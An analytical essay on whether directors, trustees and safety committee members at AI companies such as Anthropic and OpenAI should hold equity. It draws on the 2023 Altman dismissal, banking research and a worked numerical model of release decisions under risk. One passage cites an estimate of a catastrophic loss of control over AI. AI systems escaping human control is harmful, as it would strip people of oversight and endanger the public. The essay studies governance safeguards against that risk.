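| Anthropic's trustees | Elect four of seven directors | None |
| Anthropic's founders | Control the vote for the other three directors | About 240 million shares each before gifts |
| Directors elected by Anthropic's trustees | A majority of the board if every seat is filled | Nasdaq allows independent directors to own shares |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | Appoint and remove the company's directors | None for Altman in October 2025; the Foundation itself owned 26% |
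| OpenAI's safety and security committee | Can halt the release of a model | No ban among Delaware's listed conditions |
| Outside directors of Alphabet and Meta | One vote each on the board | Restricted stock as part of their pay |

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI has already had one open conflict between directors without equity and people with a lot of it. On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, who was also a member, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outside directors with no equity in OpenAI. The fourth, co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a financial interest in the company.

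Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI, only a small indirect interest through an investment fund. Most of the money at risk belonged to employees and to investors such as Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Employees were about to be able to sell some of their equity at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board.

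These events show that directors without equity may be willing to act against a successful chief executive. They also show that a board's legal right to dismiss someone may give it little power in practice if the staff can leave together and a rich investor will employ them.

Equity's effect on the outcome is harder to judge. Many employees stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed, but they may also have trusted Altman or been angry that the board gave so little explanation. Their letter would probably have looked much the same whatever their motives.

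Altman's dismissal was also not a clear test of whether directors with no financial stake will stop a dangerous product. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. OpenAI said he had no personal financial interest in the fund. People still disagree about whether the board was right to dismiss him, so the case can't show whether directors with shares would have decided better.

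## How far the findings apply to AI company overseers

Nobody has measured how AI overseers' equity stakes affect their decisions, and OpenAI's board crisis is a single, disputed case. Any rule about what these overseers should own therefore has to rely on research from other industries, especially banking.

### Who bears the losses

The bank in the earlier example owed $90 billion and had $12 billion of its owners' money. Anthropic relies far more on equity. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. At the offer price, its shares were worth about $1.4 trillion. Rijo reports that Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent, at 9% interest. Even if Anthropic used the whole amount, the notes would equal about 3% of the value of its shares. Shareholders of a company with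 so little debt have few chances to take risks with lenders' money.

Anthropic's suppliers and their lenders are more exposed. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers that build data centres to meet those orders could lose heavily if its sales stopped growing. OpenAI has committed about $1.15 trillion to its suppliers over a decade, according to *The economics of the AI boom*, and much of the $170 billion or more it has raised in equity came from the same suppliers. OpenAI's partners had taken on about $96 billion of debt by late 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited by Fortune (2025). Deposit insurance doesn't protect these lenders, so they have a reason to charge more interest on riskier loans. Risk-shifting onto lenders is therefore probably a smaller problem at AI companies than at banks, though it could grow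 if borrowing replaces equity.

Anthropic justifies its trust by arguing that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the public has no contract through which to demand payment for risk or harm. Its examples are factory pollution and the danger that banks pose to the financial system. The larger such harms are, the less Anthropic expects the usual arrangements, in which directors answer to stockholders and often receive shares, to serve the public. If that is right, the bargaining position of the people most at risk from AI is closer to that of DuPont's neighbours than to that of a bank's depositors.

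### An invented release decision

An invented example shows how far shareholders' interests can differ from everyone else's. A company is worth 1,000. Releasing a new model now would add 50 to its value, but with probability p the model would instead cause a disaster that destroys the company and does 20,000 of harm to other people. If the company does not release the model, nothing changes.

Shareholders gain on average from the release if

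(1 − p) × 1,050 > 1,000, which means p < 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 4.8%.

Counting everyone's losses, a disaster costs 21,000, so the release is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 50 > p × 21,000, which means p < 50 ÷ 21,050, or about 0.24%.

An executive with options to buy all the company's shares at today's value gets nothing if the company waits. The release is worth (1 − p) × 50 to that executive, which is positive whenever p is below 1.

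If the risk is 2%, shareholders would gain 29 on average from the release, while other people would lose 400. Directors who served shareholders perfectly would approve the release.

Older options are less dangerous than new ones. An option holder who can buy the company's shares for K finds the release attractive when p is below 50 ÷ (1,050 − K). Anthropic's old options have an exercise price of $1.30, which is under 2% of the offer price. On the example's scale, K would be about 16 and the threshold about 4.8%, almost the same as for a shareholder.

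Shareholders in the example have some reason for caution because they could lose 1,000, much as the owners of a bank with a valuable charter have a reason to avoid failure. If the company were worth only 100, its shareholders would gain from the same release at any risk below 33%. This suggests that equity stakes are most dangerous at an AI company that is falling behind.

### What liability and delayed sale would change

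Now suppose the owners had to pay L after a disaster, in addition to losing the company. Shareholders would gain from the release only if

p < 50 ÷ (1,050 + L).

For option holders who faced the same charge, the threshold would be 50 ÷ (50 + L).

Rules on selling matter too. Suppose investors do not notice the danger, the company's value rises to 1,050 on release, and any disaster happens a year later. A shareholder who can sell a fraction s of their shares before then gains if

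p < 50 ÷ (1,050 × (1 − s)).

| Rule | Shareholders gain on average | Option holders gain on average |
|---|---|---|
| They can sell everything before a disaster | Even if disaster is certain | Even if disaster is certain |
| They can sell half before a disaster | If p is below 9.5% | Even if disaster is certain |
| They must hold until the outcome is clear | If p is below 4.8% | If p is below 100% |
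| They must hold, and pay 1,000 after a disaster | If p is below 2.4% | If p is below 4.8% |
| They must hold, and pay 20,000 after a disaster | If p is below 0.24% | If p is below 0.25% |

The table shows what the owners would pay as a group, so someone with 0.1% of the company would pay 0.1% of the charge.

Long holding periods prevent people from selling their shares before a disaster, but they cannot lower a shareholder's threshold below 4.8%. They would make no difference on average if the share price already reflected the risk.

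Ordinary corporate liability would not lower the threshold either, since a court cannot collect 20,000 from a company that no longer exists. The law would have to hold shareholders personally liable, as double liability did, or require the company to buy insurance before the release. An accurately priced policy covering the full 20,000 would lower the threshold to about 0.24%, but an insurer might be unable to estimate p or pay such a large claim. Some liability rules also depend on what someone knew or intended, and *AI Accountability from the Outside In* warns that an AI system may cause harm when no person had the required knowledge or intent.

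### Dangers that leave no record

After 2008, researchers could compare banks by their share returns, profits and failures. No AI company has caused a disaster like the one in the example, so researchers cannot compare overseers who prevented one with overseers who did not.

A clean record would reveal little about how much risk a company is taking. A company that took a 1% risk of disaster with every release would have an 82% chance of making 20 releases without one. It would be taking four times the acceptable risk, yet its overseers could look excellent by every measure in the bank studies.

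AI overseers therefore have to rely on estimates of risk, and estimates from people with relevant knowledge are uncomfortably high. Paul Christiano estimates a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year, though his figure covers the whole industry, not one release. If a single release in the example carried a 4% risk, shareholders would still gain on average, but the risk would be about 17 times the acceptable level when everyone's losses are counted.

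The experiment on audit committees may be a better guide here than the bank studies. Stock-like pay changed how its participants reported uncertain information, and much of a safety overseer's job is judging such information. Applying the result to AI safety is still an inference, because the participants were dealing with accounts.

### Stakes that outgrow a director's other wealth

A director who joined an AI company early may have most of their wealth in its shares. If the director in the earlier example, whose old Anthropic options were worth $8.2 million, has $1 million in other savings and judges gains and losses in proportion to total wealth, they would favour the hypothetical release only if the risk, p, were below about 1.9%. With $100 million in other savings, they would accept a risk of up to about 4.6%.

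Concentrated wealth therefore makes the director more careful, as the research on executives' shareholdings suggests. But 1.9% is still eight times the 0.24% threshold for everyone together, and no realistic stake would make the director cautious enough to close the gap.

A large stake can also make it costly to disagree. A director who resigns in protest may forfeit any unvested shares, which could be worth far more than the $900,000 in fees that discouraged the director in the earlier example.

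A large enough disaster could also kill the overseers and their families. That gives them a reason for caution that bank directors did not have, but it applies equally to directors with and without shares.

### When a rival may release first

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that safety-minded overseers at one or two companies are unlikely to do society much good. If those companies abandon a profitable but dangerous project, rivals will rush to take it up, or the engineers may leave and build it elsewhere.

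Anthropic has used a similar argument. Mowshowitz interprets its stock market filing to mean that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. When the company dropped an earlier promise to pause dangerous training, co-founder Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asks in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead companies to reconsider their safeguards.

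Competition makes shareholders more willing to take risks. If waiting let a rival take business worth 100, the company in the example would be worth 900 after waiting, and its shareholders would gain from releasing at any risk below 14.3%. An overseer without shares would not personally bear the loss of 100.

The effect on outsiders depends on what the rival would do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rival will release an equally dangerous model if the company waits. Waiting then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm to outsiders. An overseer who weighed the company's own gains and losses against the harm that waiting would prevent would release the model if p were below about 1.6%.

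But the rival's owners would make the same gain and take the same risk. When they are included, the release is still worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.24%, though the decision matters less because the rival will probably go ahead anyway. If each release carries a separate danger, waiting also removes all the danger the company's release would add.

The claim that a rival will take the same risk anyway needs evidence in each case. A director who owns shares has a financial reason to accept that claim too easily.

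### Overseers who do too little or too much

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that any board structure can solve the problem. Soon after OpenAI's crisis, he wrote that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted in Fried and Reiter). *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023), published in Board Agenda, reports his view that governments will have to deal with catastrophic risk and that new forms of corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

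On this view, overseers without shares will do too little, because founders, investors and employees all want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen but think such overseers may also do too much. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the companies set up a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission.

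The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The decision hurt investors. It also led to the opposite of what the directors wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

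Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman endangered the company, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing ventures. A law firm's investigation weakens the comparison, because it found that safety concerns had not led to Altman's dismissal. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors' motives are uncertain. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

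The directors in Fried and Reiter's cases had no financial stake, and investors had no power to remove them. Either fact could explain what happened, so the cases do not show that owning shares would have improved the directors' judgement. Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of stockholders dismiss the overseers, as Anthropic's original arrangements did. They accept that this also weakens the overseers' ability to protect the public.

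They also question comparisons with companies controlled by charitable bodies, such as Novo Nordisk and Hershey. Those bodies depend on the companies' profits, so their record is little evidence that overseers without shares would stop a profitable product that endangered the public.

Anthropic keeps its trustees financially separate from the company, but says it is "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". OpenAI instead gave its controlling foundation a large stake and put most of the foundation's directors on the company's board, so that, in words quoted by Fried and Reiter, its "mission, long-term incentives, and commercial success advance together". Both companies have an interest in defending the structures they chose.

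### Founders and executives

No study has compared pay arrangements at AI companies, so the arguments for and against each one are inferences from research in other settings and from the arithmetic in the invented example.

The view that owners work harder is most convincing for founders and executives, because they control the daily work and many hold stakes large enough to affect their decisions. Shares they must keep for years are probably better than shares they can sell quickly, and much better than new options with an exercise price near the current share price.

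The best argument against relying on long-held shares is that some harms never affect the share price, or affect it only decades later, as at DuPont. The study of medical device recalls also found that chief executives with larger stakes waited longer to withdraw faulty products.

Deferred cash might restrain a manager with a small stake, but it would add little for a founder. Suppose a founder has $4 billion in shares and would also lose $100 million in deferred pay if a disaster occurred. The deferred pay would lower the highest chance of disaster the founder would accept only from about 4.8% to 4.7%. Someone other than the founders therefore needs the power to refuse a release.

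Removing an executive's stake in the company would not remove every conflict of interest. Altman received no equity in OpenAI's restructuring, but Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that his extensive investments in other companies will face closer scrutiny because of OpenAI's plan to list its shares.

### Outside directors

Outside directors make ordinary business decisions as well as safety decisions. A board that approves hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts can waste a great deal of money, and long-held shares give its members a reason to examine those contracts. Studies linking directors' holdings to profits support this, though selection may explain much of the link.

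Whether the same shares would distort a safety decision depends on how much they are worth. A director with a typical yearly grant of $190,000 would gain $9,500 if the hypothetical release succeeded, which probably would not change many votes. The director with $8.2 million in shares would gain about $410,000. If a board pays its directors in shares, limiting the total value of each director's stake may therefore matter more than the size of the yearly grant.

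Fixed cash pay avoids this temptation. A director paid only in cash gains nothing from the release and would lose future fees if a disaster destroyed the company, so money alone would lead the director to refuse whenever there was any risk of disaster. That could be too cautious. If p were 0.1%, refusing would forgo a release worth 29 on average to everyone combined.

Paying directors in cash does not solve the earlier problems of effort and reappointment. Longer terms and independent advisers would help, but a ban on owning shares would still be necessary because directors could use their cash pay to buy shares.

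A board could instead combine directors who own shares with directors who do not. Shareholding directors would have a reason to resist waste and needless delay, while the others could judge safety with no money of their own at stake. But executives and investors, who usually know the company best, might persuade or outvote the directors without shares. A mixed board would probably work best if directors without shares had the final say on dangerous releases and the whole board made ordinary business decisions.

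### Safety committee members and trustees

The case for no stake is strongest for a safety committee. Its members matter most when the risk is between 0.24% and 4.8%, because in that range shareholders would gain from the release but society as a whole would lose. An equity stake would give members a reason to approve it. Members without shares need other reasons to work hard, such as a good fee, their own staff and a duty to explain their decisions.

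Overseers also need decisions to reach them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that Altman or his chosen substitute makes the final decision on whether an OpenAI model is safe enough to release, though the safety committee can step in. The law professor Kevin Frazier had seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's board must make this decision. Even a committee with ideal incentives can do little if executives release a dangerous model before the committee hears about it.

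An organisation's equity stake can also influence the overseers who serve it. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 5% rise in the value of its existing shares would add about $7 billion, while the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, tells Stokel-Walker that since many of the foundation's directors also oversee the business, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The directors could put the money towards causes they care about.

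Trustees who elect directors need shares even less than a safety committee does. They do not monitor spending closely, and stockholders have other ways to protect themselves. Shares would also give trustees a reason to choose directors who favour growth. The main argument against trustees with no stake is that too much depends on who they are. Frazier calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Fixed pay and a ban on related investments would remove some temptations but would not give a trustee good judgment.

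Trustees also need protection from stockholders. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said the stockholder majority needed to change the trust without the trustees' consent would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. If stockholders can still dismiss trustees for blocking a profitable release, the trustees may be reluctant to block one, even though they would lose no money.
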